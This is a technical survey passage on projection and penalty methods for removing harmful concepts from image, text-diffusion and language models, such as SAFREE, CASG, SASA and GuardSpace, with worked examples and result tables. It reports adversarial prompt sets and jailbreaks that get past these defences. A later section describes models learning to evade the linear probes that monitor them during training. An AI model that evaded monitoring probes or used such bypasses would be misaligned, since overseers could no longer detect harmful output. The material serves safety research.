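3. For each token i in the prompt, average the embeddings of all the other tokens and compute dᵢ, the length of the part of this average that lies outside the unsafe span.
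4. Flag token i if dᵢ is more than 1% larger than the mean of the other distances.
5. Replace each flagged embedding pᵢ with P_I(I − P_C)pᵢ, where P_I projects onto the span of the original prompt. Keep the other tokens as they are.
6. Use the edited prompt for some of the denoising steps and the original prompt for the rest.

The projector looks different from the earlier P = VVᵀ because phrase embeddings aren't orthonormal. The factor (CᵀC)⁻¹ corrects for their lengths and overlaps. If C is the single vector (3, 4), then CᵀC = 25, and dividing CCᵀ by 25 gives the projector onto the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

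Step 3 assumes that removing a harmful word moves the rest of the prompt away from the unsafe span. Suppose the second coordinate is the unsafe direction, and a prompt has three harmless tokens at (1, 0) and a harmful one at (0.6, 0.8). Without the harmful token, the average of the remaining tokens is at distance 1 from the span. Without one of the harmless tokens, the distance is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87. SAFREE therefore flags only the harmful token.

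But the distance dᵢ depends only on the parts of the embeddings outside the span, not on the harmful component itself. A token stands out because its outside part is short or points away from those of the other tokens. If the harmful token were (1, 0.8), all four distances would be 1 and SAFREE would flag nothing, even though the harmful component would still be 0.8. The test is reasonable as long as token embeddings have similar lengths, because a large component inside the span then leaves less outside it. The test also compares tokens only with each other, so it can flag a token in a harmless prompt merely because that token differs from the rest.

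The second projection in Step 5 can partly undo the first. For example, if the unsafe direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the prompt's span is the horizontal axis, the token (1, 0) has an unsafe component of 0.6. Removing that component gives (0.64, −0.48). Projecting the result back onto the prompt's span gives (0.64, 0), which has an unsafe component of 0.38, so the second projection restores more than half of what the first removed.

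The number of steps that use the edited prompt depends on how much projection would change the prompt as a whole:

t′ = 10 · σ(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

SAFREE uses the edited prompt for steps numbered up to t′, rounded to a whole number. Yoon and colleagues describe this as filtering harder when a prompt is undesirable and staying close to the original model otherwise. But the formula can't adjust the filtering much in either direction, because the cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, which keeps t′ between 5 and 8.8. Harmless prompts are protected mainly because SAFREE may flag none of their tokens, which leaves the prompt unchanged.

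SAFREE also adjusts the picture, rather than the prompt alone. It compares the picture's coarse features under the original and edited prompts and scales some of them down.

### What SAFREE achieved

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and measured how often prompts from five sets still produced nudity. One set, I2P, is a general collection of inappropriate prompts, and researchers built the other four to get past safeguards. Among the methods compared, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the predicted noise away from the prediction for a list of harmful keywords, RECE edits the model's weights using a formula, and MACE fine-tunes them.

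| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |

SAFREE did much better than SLD, the other method here that doesn't change the model's weights, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still got past it. Yoon and colleagues say that SAFREE beat every training-free method on every attack, but RECE did very slightly better on P4D. MACE was safer throughout but damaged ordinary pictures more. On TIFA, which checks whether a picture contains what its prompt asked for, MACE lowered the score from 0.803 to 0.711, while SAFREE lowered it only to 0.790.

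SAFREE also helped with newer models, without any training. On the four adversarial sets, it reduced the rates for SDXL (2023) from 35–71% to 17–29%, and for Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) from 53–72% to 17–43%. For the video generator CogVideoX-5B (2024), the share of videos that GPT-4o rated unsafe fell from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 73% to 64% for racism prompts.

Projecting flagged tokens kept pictures only slightly closer to those of the unmodified model than replacing the tokens with an empty embedding did. FID, which measures the difference here, was 36.5 with projection and 37.6 with replacement. MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded less often with replacement (51.2%) than with projection (59.7%). So choosing the right tokens may matter more than how SAFREE edits them.

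In a test on artists' styles, SAFREE also affected styles it was not meant to remove. Yoon and colleagues put "Van Gogh" on the list and asked GPT-4o to pick the artist of each picture from five names. It picked Van Gogh for 35% of the pictures meant to be in his style, down from 95%, while its accuracy on other artists fell from 95% to 85%. By a measure of visual difference, SAFREE changed the other artists' pictures more than twice as much as any competing method did.

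### A list of phrases instead of leading components

SAFREE is convenient because anyone can change what it blocks by editing a list of phrases. But its projector treats all directions in the span of the phrase embeddings alike, whereas PCA or SVD ranks directions and keeps only the leading ones. Suppose that two near-synonyms have the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). SVD without centring finds one direction with 99.8% of the total squared length, and normally only that direction would be kept. SAFREE's projector covers the whole plane and removes both coordinates, including the second direction, which is just the difference between the two phrases and could be a matter of grammar.

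The list also has no matching harmless phrases whose embeddings could be subtracted, so each phrase's embedding keeps everything the encoder represents about it, including whatever all short phrases share. SAFREE has no equivalent of ProFS's step for protecting the average embedding. It limits the damage by editing only flagged tokens and projecting back into the prompt's span, but this doesn't separate harm from the rest of a phrase's meaning.

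### Adding safe concepts

Cao, He and colleagues (2025), in *PurifyGen*, add a second list, of clean concepts such as "purity" and "modesty". Their printed formulas don't quite match their description, which is as follows. A token counts as risky if it lies closer to the span of the toxic list than to that of the clean list. The method then replaces it with the sum of two vectors, the token without its toxic part and the token's projection onto the clean span:

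p* = (I − P_C)p + P_R p

Unlike SAFREE's test, this comparison gives each token a reference point that doesn't depend on its neighbours. The sum is harder to justify. If a token's clean component is perpendicular to the toxic span, the sum counts it twice. If the clean and toxic spans aren't perpendicular, the second term can bring toxic content back. With the toxic direction (1, 0), the clean direction (0.6, 0.8) and the token (1, 0), the first term is zero and the second is (0.36, 0.48), so 0.36 of the toxic component returns. The spans seem unlikely to be perpendicular in practice, since "modesty" and "nudity" concern the same subject.

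On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Cao and colleagues report lower rates for PurifyGen than for SAFREE on all five sets of nudity prompts. However, they list SAFREE at 29.5% on Ring-A-Bell, while Yoon and colleagues reported 11.4%, which is lower than PurifyGen's 12.6%. On P4D, Yoon and colleagues reported 38.4% for SAFREE, close to PurifyGen's 37.7%. Cao and colleagues' table may contain a mix-up, because its SAFREE figures for these two sets and for FID are identical to those for a version of PurifyGen without the clean list. The UnlearnDiff results, 28.2% for SAFREE and 17.4% for PurifyGen, don't have this problem.

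The clean list did help within PurifyGen. Adding it lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 29.5% to 12.6%, but the P4D rate only from 41.2% to 37.7%.

### When kinds of harm share one list

A deployed generator has to avoid violence, hate and illegal activity as well as nudity, and the obvious solution is to put all their keywords on one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found that this can remove most of the protection. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and changed only the keywords that the safeguard used. Automatic classifiers judged the pictures. The table combines their SLD results with the SAFREE results from the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, and gives the share of harmful pictures:

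| Keywords | Sexual prompts, SLD | Violent prompts, SLD | Sexual prompts, SAFREE | Violent prompts, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 72.6% | 41.0% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 68.8% | 22.0% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | 67.6% | 31.0% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% | 41.0% | 31.0% |
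| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 63.0% | 26.6% |

With SLD, sexual keywords nearly eliminated harmful pictures from sexual prompts, but the full list of keywords left almost half of them harmful. Steering sexual prompts away from hate produced 26 more harmful pictures in 500, though some of that increase could be chance. The choice of keywords mattered much less for violent prompts, where every set reduced the number of harmful pictures, including the sexual keywords. The conflict therefore depends heavily on which categories are involved.

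Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to the directions themselves. In SLD, each category's direction comes from the difference between the noise predicted for its keywords and the noise predicted for the user's prompt. If two such directions are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), so only a tenth of the push along the first direction remains.

They looked for this cancellation in two ways. First, they plotted the category directions on their top three principal components. Some arrows overlapped and others pointed in opposite directions, and the pattern changed between denoising steps. This is weak evidence on its own, because directions that share a large common part can look opposed if PCA subtracts their mean first.

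The second measure is more direct. It projects the pooled direction g onto a category's unit direction and divides by the length of g:

retention = (g · g_k) / ‖g‖

Retention is the cosine between the pooled direction and a single category's direction. A value near 1 means that the pooled direction still points away from that category, and a negative value means that it pushes prompts towards the category. For sexual prompts, retention of the sexual direction was low and fluctuated between steps. The cosine doesn't measure how much shorter the pooled vector has become, so it captures only part of the loss.

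Cancellation can't fully explain SAFREE's results, because SAFREE removes a span instead of adding vectors. If the full list includes the sexual phrases, its span contains theirs, so removing the larger span also removes everything in the smaller one. The rise from 32.6% to 63.0% must come from another part of the procedure. A different span may change which tokens SAFREE flags, and projecting back onto the prompt's span may restore more of the harmful component. The experiments don't test these possibilities.

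More specific wording also helped. With a list of 42 more specific keywords, SLD with all categories left 25.8% of the pictures from sexual prompts harmful, about half the rate with the standard 20 keywords. The loss from using the full list instead of the matching category was also smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, where the rate was 18.2% with the full list, 7.8% with the matching category and 51.0% for the unguarded model.

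### Steering away from one category at a time

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, CASG, chooses a harm category before it intervenes. With SLD, it computes every category's harmful direction at each denoising step and takes the cosine of each with the direction in which the prompt is moving the image. It then steers away only from the category with the highest cosine, which can change as the image develops. With SAFREE, it finds the category whose span best matches the prompt and applies the usual projection with that category's phrases.

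On T2VSafetyBench, a broader set of 3,443 harmful prompts, CASG reduced SLD's rate of harmful pictures from 25.2% to 9.8%. The paper's headline figure of 15.4% is this drop in percentage points. CASG reduced SAFREE's rate only from 41.5% to 37.5%. A change of keywords explains part of CASG's gain with SLD. Replacing the standard keywords with synonyms lowered plain SLD's rate to 14.8%, and adding CASG then lowered it to 10.6%.

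On I2P, CASG cut SLD's rate by 61% for sexual content and 27% for illegal activity, but by only 1% for harassment. Picture quality hardly changed. The method is weak on prompts that combine two kinds of harm, because it steers away from only one at each step.

### Letting a classifier choose the phrases

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a report from Alibaba, uses a trained classifier to choose the phrases. The classifier takes the averaged prompt embedding and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob. The system blocks the worst prompts, lets harmless ones through unchanged and edits those in between.

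The editing step, called SAGE, follows SAFREE with several changes. Its list has 34 concepts in English and Chinese: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and two for each character. Only the groups that the classifier has flagged enter the matrix C, so SAGE doesn't remove sexual directions from the prompt for a bloody scene with no sexual content. If a prompt carries several risks, SAGE still pools their groups.

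SAGE also reverses the order of the projections. It first projects a token onto the prompt's span and then removes the unsafe part, which gives (I − P_C)P_I pᵢ. In the earlier example, the result is (0.64, −0.48), which has no unsafe component but lies outside the prompt's span. SAFREE projects onto the span last, so its result stays in the span but can leave some of the unsafe component.

SAFREE's yes-or-no test becomes a gate. Let rᵢ be the distance for token i divided by the mean of the others. SAGE computes

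γᵢ = σ((rᵢ − 1 − α) / τ)

and uses it as DSAS does, to mix the original and projected embeddings. Suppose that α and τ are both 0.01. A token with a ratio of 1.00 then moves 27% of the way to its projected version and one with a ratio of 1.02 moves 73%, whereas SAFREE would move them 0% and 100%. The threshold α varies by category and model, and τ can take different values above and below the threshold. *InGuard* warns that a larger τ below the threshold causes more editing there, so the gate doesn't automatically protect harmless tokens.

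The tests used five open models from 2025 and 2026. Among the prompts that the classifier had flagged, the researchers counted how many unsafe pictures became safe and how many harmless pictures changed in meaning:

| Model | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, SAGE | Harmless but altered, SAFREE | Harmless but altered, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
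| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE beat SAFREE on both measures in every model, but it left between a third and 70% of the unsafe pictures unsafe. The comparison covers the whole configuration, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the flagged groups, the gate or the thresholds chosen for each model. A picture also counts as made safe if it no longer resembles what the user asked for.

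The complete system includes a detector that inspects the picture about halfway through denoising. It reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, counting blocked requests as safe. SAGE alone fixed few pictures in some models, so blocking and detection must have provided much of the protection. The system disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for separate classifiers placed before and after the generator. The classifier's training data came from the same pipeline as the test prompts, which probably favours it.

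The study also suggests that a defence's score on older benchmark prompts in 2022 models is a poor guide to its value in current ones. The MMA-Diffusion prompts produced nudity 95.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 1% to 26% of the time in these five models, although the two studies judged the pictures differently.

### Editing the codebook of an autoregressive generator

Autoregressive image generators predict a picture one token at a time, much as language models predict text. Each token stands for a small visual pattern, and a codebook stores its embedding. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a way to remove a harm subspace from this codebook. The edit changes what the model can draw, so it can help when an innocent prompt leads to a harmful picture. In the paper's example, a request for a painting of a gorgeous woman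 produces nudity.

The method goes back to contrast pairs, which the model makes for itself. It generates pictures, judges which are unsafe, and rewrites the prompts behind the unsafe ones with as few changes as possible. For each pair, it records the codebook embeddings of the K tokens in both pictures as two matrices, Fᵢᵘ for the unsafe picture and Fᵢˢ for the safe one. It averages their differences over n pairs and applies SVD:

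E = (1/n) Σ(Fᵢᵘ − Fᵢˢ) = UΣVᵀ

The leading columns of V span the harm subspace, and the method subtracts the codebook's projection onto it. As in ProFS, E keeps the average difference. But each row of E is a position in the picture, averaged over all pairs, whereas ProFS gave each pair its own row. If harmful content makes one pair differ by (1, 1) at some position and another by (1, −1) at the same position, averaging gives (1, 0) and removes the second direction before SVD.

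To handle several kinds of harm, the method places their directions side by side in one matrix V. However, VVᵀ is a projector only if all the columns of V are orthonormal. If sexual and violent content shared exactly the same direction v, VVᵀ would count it twice, and subtracting the result at full strength would reverse the component along v instead of removing it. SAFREE's formula handles overlapping directions as long as no column is a linear combination of the others, but the method's paper doesn't mention correcting for overlap.

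Projection alone damaged ordinary pictures. On harmless captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 30.48 to 26.11. The method therefore fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures, changing it only in directions where E has almost no component. Fine-tuning raised the CLIP score to 30.19 and the TIFA score from 0.752 to 0.789, close to its original 0.793.

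In Janus-Pro 1B (2025), the share of pictures from I2P prompts that classifiers flagged as harmful fell from 12% to 4% for sexual prompts, from 39% to 21% for violent ones and from 53% to 32% for shocking ones. Five other models showed similar reductions. Repeating the whole procedure helped a little. For violent prompts, three rounds that built up to 300 pairs lowered the harmful share to 20.5%, compared with 23.5% for a single round with 300 pairs. Further rounds made almost no difference, leaving about a fifth of the pictures from violent prompts and a third of those from shocking prompts harmful.

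## Penalising harmful directions during generation and training

One can penalise a harmful component instead of deleting it, so that optimisation determines how much to remove. For a single vector, this partially removes the projection onto the harmful directions. The same isn't true when the penalty is used to train a model's weights, because the weights can change so that the same content appears in directions the penalty doesn't measure.

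### From penalty to projection

Let h be a hidden state and let the columns of V span the harm subspace, with P = VVᵀ. We want a vector z that stays close to h but has a small harmful component, so we minimise

½‖z − h‖² + (λ/2)‖Vᵀz‖²

The first term is the cost of moving away from h, and the second is the penalty, with weight λ. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

(z − h) + λPz = 0

Multiplying by I − P gives (I − P)z = (I − P)h, so the part outside the subspace stays as it was. Multiplying by P gives (1 + λ)Pz = Ph, so the part inside shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ. Together,

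z = h − [λ/(1 + λ)]Ph

This is projection removal with β = λ/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 1 halves the harmful component, and λ = 9 removes 90% of it. The component approaches zero as λ grows, but no finite λ removes it completely. In the earlier example with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), λ = 1 gives z = (1.4, 0.2), and the component along v falls from 2 to 1. Singh and colleagues chose β = 0.5 for Mistral 7B, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

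The choice of penalty determines the intervention. A linear penalty, αv·z, gives z = h − αv, which is steering by a fixed vector. If harmless text typically has a component c along v, the penalty (λ/2)(v·z − c)² moves the component towards c instead of zero.

### Shifting the choice of the next token

A similar trade-off can operate on the probabilities of the next token while the hidden states and weights stay as they are. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, call their version SASA, for self-disciplined autoregressive sampling. They embedded about 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments with the language model itself and computed a linear boundary between the two groups:

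w = Σ⁻¹(μ_safe − μ_toxic)/2,  b = (μ_safe + μ_toxic)/2

Here Σ is the within-group covariance, so w is the LDA direction up to sign and scale. Ko and colleagues use the term "subspaces" for the two sides of the boundary, but each side is a half-space.

For every candidate token y, let g(y) be the embedding of the text with y added. SASA computes its signed distance from the boundary,

m(y) = w·(g(y) − b)/‖w‖

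and applies a softmax to these distances, which turns them into positive numbers q(y) that add up to 1. If p₀ is the model's original distribution, the new distribution p minimises

KL(p‖p₀) − λ Σ p(y)q(y)

The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀, and λ sets the value of moving away from the toxic side. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

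p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(λq(y))

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have distances of 1 and −1. Then q is 0.88 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The less toxic token gets a probability of 68% with λ = 1 and 98% with λ = 5.

The position of the boundary does not affect this rule. Changing b adds the same amount to every candidate's distance, which does not change the softmax output, so only the differences between candidates matter. SASA therefore has no gate and favours the less toxic candidate even when the text is far from toxic.

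Ko and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt in two parts of RealToxicityPrompts. They compared SASA with RAD, which uses the same weighting formula but gets its scores from a separate reward model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B (2023):

| Prompts | Method | Average of the highest toxicity score per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
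|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | None | 0.323 | 19.0% | 5.14 |
| Non-toxic | RAD, λ = 500 | 0.143 | 2.7% | 6.41 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, λ = 100 | 0.146 | 3.5% | 7.34 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, λ = 500 | 0.101 | 2.1% | 7.59 |
| Challenging | None | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| Challenging | RAD, λ = 500 | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| Challenging | SASA, λ = 100 | 0.528 | 56.9% | 7.03 |
| Challenging | SASA, λ = 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

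At its strongest setting, SASA beat RAD on both measures for the challenging prompts. RAD had the better trade-off on the non-toxic prompts, reaching about the same toxicity as SASA at λ = 100 with lower perplexity. SASA's perplexity rose by 48% on non-toxic prompts and by 36% on challenging ones, which fits with SASA having no gate.

Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. Jigsaw, which helped build Perspective, also released the comments that define the boundary, so SASA and Perspective probably rely on much the same definition of toxicity. Much of what SASA missed was openly offensive language. When Ko and colleagues also banned 403 words, the average for challenging prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, though perplexity rose to 19.66.

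SASA worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), where the same average fell from 0.727 to 0.234. Ko and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of a safety-trained model carry more information about toxicity. Such a model may also offer more harmless candidates, since SASA can only reweight tokens that are already likely.

### Choosing which tokens to revise

Text diffusion models start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions over a series of steps. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SADDER, a method for these models that uses a harm direction only to decide where to intervene.

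The intervention itself comes from an earlier method, the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD). Suppose that the model's prediction D for a position is a mixture of a safe prediction S and an unsafe one U, with a share π of unsafe:

D = (1 − π)S + πU

Solving for the safe part gives

S = D + [π/(1 − π)](D − U)

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.3, the word's probability in unsafe text is 0.8, and π is 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.3 + 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.175. SAD estimates U from 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts, giving more weight to those that fit the unfinished sequence. It can't compute the odds π/(1 − π) exactly, so it uses an estimate multiplied by a tuned constant.

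SAD corrects every position that it can still change. SADDER first computes a score for each one,

s = (h − m)·v

where v is the mean-difference direction, scaled to length one, and m is the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages. It applies the correction only if s is positive, which is the same as asking whether h lies closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The midpoint matters because harmless text can have a positive component along v. If harmful tokens average 5 and harmless ones 3, a typical harmless token has a raw component of 3 but a centred score of −1, so SADDER leaves it alone.

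Yusuf and colleagues prove that the correction would be exact if its strength matched the odds of harm at each position. A yes-or-no gate doesn't supply those odds, and they say the practical method has no formal guarantee.

They tested it on LLaDA-8B-Base (2025) with 600 unsafe prompts from each of two datasets. The comparison includes CSD, which removes a harm direction from the hidden states and then regenerates tokens that still score high. The version with a warm-up applies SAD everywhere for the first eight of 32 steps and uses the gate for the next eight. Each cell gives the share of outputs that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe, then the perplexity on unsafe prompts, then the perplexity on harmless ones:

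| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% / 21.1 / 17.5 | 38.6% / 20.6 / 17.5 |
| SAD | 32.4% / 29.3 / 30.0 | 27.1% / 35.1 / 47.1 |
| SADDER | 29.4% / 42.1 / 18.4 | 29.9% / 34.6 / 27.8 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% / 31.6 / 44.3 | 24.4% / 36.9 / 44.1 |
| CSD | 22.4% / 225 / 21.6 | 15.6% / 487 / 943 |
| Best of eight outputs | 19.0% / 20.5 / 19.5 | 18.6% / 24.2 / 19.5 |

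The gate mainly helps with harmless text, where perplexity was much lower than with SAD. Its effect on safety was inconsistent. SADDER was safer than SAD on the first dataset but less safe on the second. On another model, Dream-7B-Base, SAD had the lower unsafe rate on both datasets. CSD had low unsafe rates, but achieved them partly by making the text less coherent. Generating eight outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward did better than SADDER on almost every measure, but took eight times as much compute.

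SADDER gave only limited protection against jailbreaks. On Dream-7B-Instruct, the version with a warm-up lowered the success rate of one attack from 51.7% to 42.7% and of another from 82.0% to 78.7%. It also cut refusals of safe prompts from 55.5% to 17.9%, but harmful answers to comparable unsafe prompts rose from zero to 6.9%.

### When the penalty trains the weights

The derivation at the start treats h as given and penalises any move away from it. Training has neither feature. The usual objective is

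task loss + λ × (harmful component of the hidden states)

and both the hidden states and the layers that use them can change. Suppose that a network represents the amount c of some harmful content as the hidden state (c, 0), and that the next layer computes its output as 1·h₁ + 0·h₂. A penalty on h₁² pushes c down, but the network can also switch to the hidden state (0, c) and the output 0·h₁ + 1·h₂. The penalty is then zero and the output is exactly what it was. Simply halving h₁ and doubling the weight that reads it would cut the penalty by three quarters, again without changing the output.

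Training won't necessarily lead to these solutions. Removing the behaviour may be easier, particularly if the task doesn't need it. The penalty can be low after training in either case, so telling them apart requires measuring the behaviour itself and checking whether a newly trained probe can still detect the content.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran these checks on Gemma-3-1B, a small 2025 model without safety training. They prompted it to respond to toxic reader comments and trained linear probes on its average hidden state at layer 20 to detect toxic responses. They then used the probes in two ways. In the DPO experiments, a probe scored five responses to each prompt, and the model learned to prefer the one with the lowest score to the one with the highest. In the penalty experiments, the model trained on toxic comments with this objective:

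language-modelling loss + λ × (toxicity probability according to the probe)

The table shows the AUROC of the probes used in training, probes held out from it, and new probes trained afterwards. The toxicity rate before training was 22% to 23%.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
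| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments with penalty | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The DPO results look encouraging because toxicity fell and the probes kept working. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell high-scoring from low-scoring responses encourages the model to preserve what the probes detect. A simpler explanation is that the original model generated all the responses and the probe scored them before DPO began, so later changes to the hidden states could not improve the scores. DPO with a probe as the judge therefore puts little pressure on the model to evade that probe.

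The penalty does apply such pressure, and it achieved much less. Only three fewer responses in 100 were toxic than after training without the penalty, and that difference could be chance. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while new probes did as well as before or better. Wehner and Fritz read this as partial evasion. There could be more evasion than that despite the high AUROCs, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the responses. If all the scores fell together, as probably happened in Wang and colleagues' BERT test, the ranking would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic text.

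The study used one random seed and 100 test prompts, so its results aren't conclusive. Other work that Wehner and Fritz cite has mixed results. Papadatos and Freedman reduced flattery of users by penalising a probe's predictions. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models can learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that two other probe designs resisted evasion. On this evidence, a probe used as a training target should not also be the only check on the result.

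### Retraining a text encoder

Moving a harmful concept to a new place in the embedding space only works if a later layer adapts to the new encoding. Distorting Embedding Space (DES), a NeurIPS 2025 method, retrains only the text encoder of an image generator and leaves the network that draws the picture unchanged, so if the encoder moved "nudity" to a new place, that network would not have learned to draw nudity from it.

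Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, start from 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, they search all the safe ones for the embedding s* least similar to it. They then subtract a multiple of n, the embedding of the word "nudity", to get a target:

t = s* − a·n/‖n‖

Training minimises three costs, each built from terms of the form 1 − cosine:

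- The unsafe cost pulls the new embedding of each unsafe prompt towards its target t.
- The safe cost keeps the new embedding of each safe prompt close to its original, s. It also contains a term that adds a·n/‖n‖ to the new embedding before comparing it with s.
- The neutralisation cost pulls the embedding of "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt.

The extra term in the safe cost helps preserve safe prompts but also pushes them away from nudity, because it reaches zero only if the new embedding is a positive multiple of s minus a·n/‖n‖. Ahn and Jung intend the term to hold clearly safe prompts in place more firmly than ambiguous ones.

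On Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), DES reduced the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts from 78.0% to 0.5%. AdvUnlearn, another method that retrains the encoder, reached 1.4%. On FLUX.1 (2024), DES reduced the rate from 56.4% to 8.9%. DES did little harm to Stable Diffusion's ordinary images. Their CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52, and their FID improved slightly. Training DES took 90 seconds.

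Attackers who could use the retrained encoder to optimise their prompts succeeded more often, averaging 6.5% across four attacks and reaching 18.3% with the most effective one. Some prompts therefore still lead to embeddings that the picture network draws as nudity. Ahn and Jung also show that the cosine between adversarial prompts and the nudity embedding changed from positive to negative, but the training pushed unsafe prompts in this direction, so the pictures are better evidence.

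Ahn and Jung report that 76.6% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts got past SAFREE, while Yoon and colleagues report 11.4% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts or the detector's settings may have differed, so the comparison with SAFREE needs some care.

### Keeping fine-tuning away from harmful prompts

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, even when only a few of the training examples are harmful. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that protects the refusals by constraining the weights. GuardSpace builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition BA, the product of two thin matrices.

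Let the columns of X be the inputs that a layer receives when the model reads a set of harmful prompts. The null space here consists of all directions perpendicular to every column of X. If N is the projector onto it, then NX = 0, and GuardSpace replaces BA with BAN:

(W + BAN)X = WX + BA(NX) = WX

The method also adjusts W at the start so that the model's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. The layer's output on these inputs stays the same no matter how training changes A and B. A large penalty on ‖BAX‖² would approximate this effect, and GuardSpace corresponds to the limit as the penalty grows. Because the constraint covers the layer's whole input, the update can't change the layer's output on these prompts through another direction that a probe misses.

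The guarantee applies only to inputs in the span of X. If X contains just (1, 0), then N keeps the second coordinate, and an update that adds x₂ to the output leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But the same update changes the output for an unseen harmful input, (0.9, 0.4), by 0.4. In practice, the set of prompts has to be varied enough to represent other harmful prompts.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) on school mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They then measured accuracy on the problems and the share of unsafe responses to new malicious prompts:

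| Version | Unsafe responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace with LoRA's usual starting values | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides most of the protection. GuardSpace's other component, which starts the adapters from the parts of W that matter least for harmful prompts, mainly helps accuracy here. On four other models, GuardSpace averaged 7.6% unsafe responses, compared with 53.5% for LoRA and 6.7% before fine-tuning. The unsafe share also depended on the number of prompts used. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 or more.

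It is less clear that the protected directions have much to do with harm. X contains the full inputs rather than the differences between harmful and harmless ones, so it includes grammar, topic and common words. The default prompts are sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, not requests, yet they protect the refusal of requests. A projector built from 520 harmless prompts would be an informative control. The formulas also require directions in which the inputs have exactly zero variance. If the 520 prompts average more than eight tokens, they give a layer with 4,096 input dimensions more than 4,096 input vectors, which could easily leave no such directions. The implementation presumably treats very small variances as zero.

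### Removing alignment directions from weight updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version, applied SVD to the difference for each weight matrix, and took the leading directions as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and projected the resulting weight update away from the candidate subspace to try to remove the harmful part of what the model had learned.

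Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. The results were similar when the subspace came from training only on safe answers.

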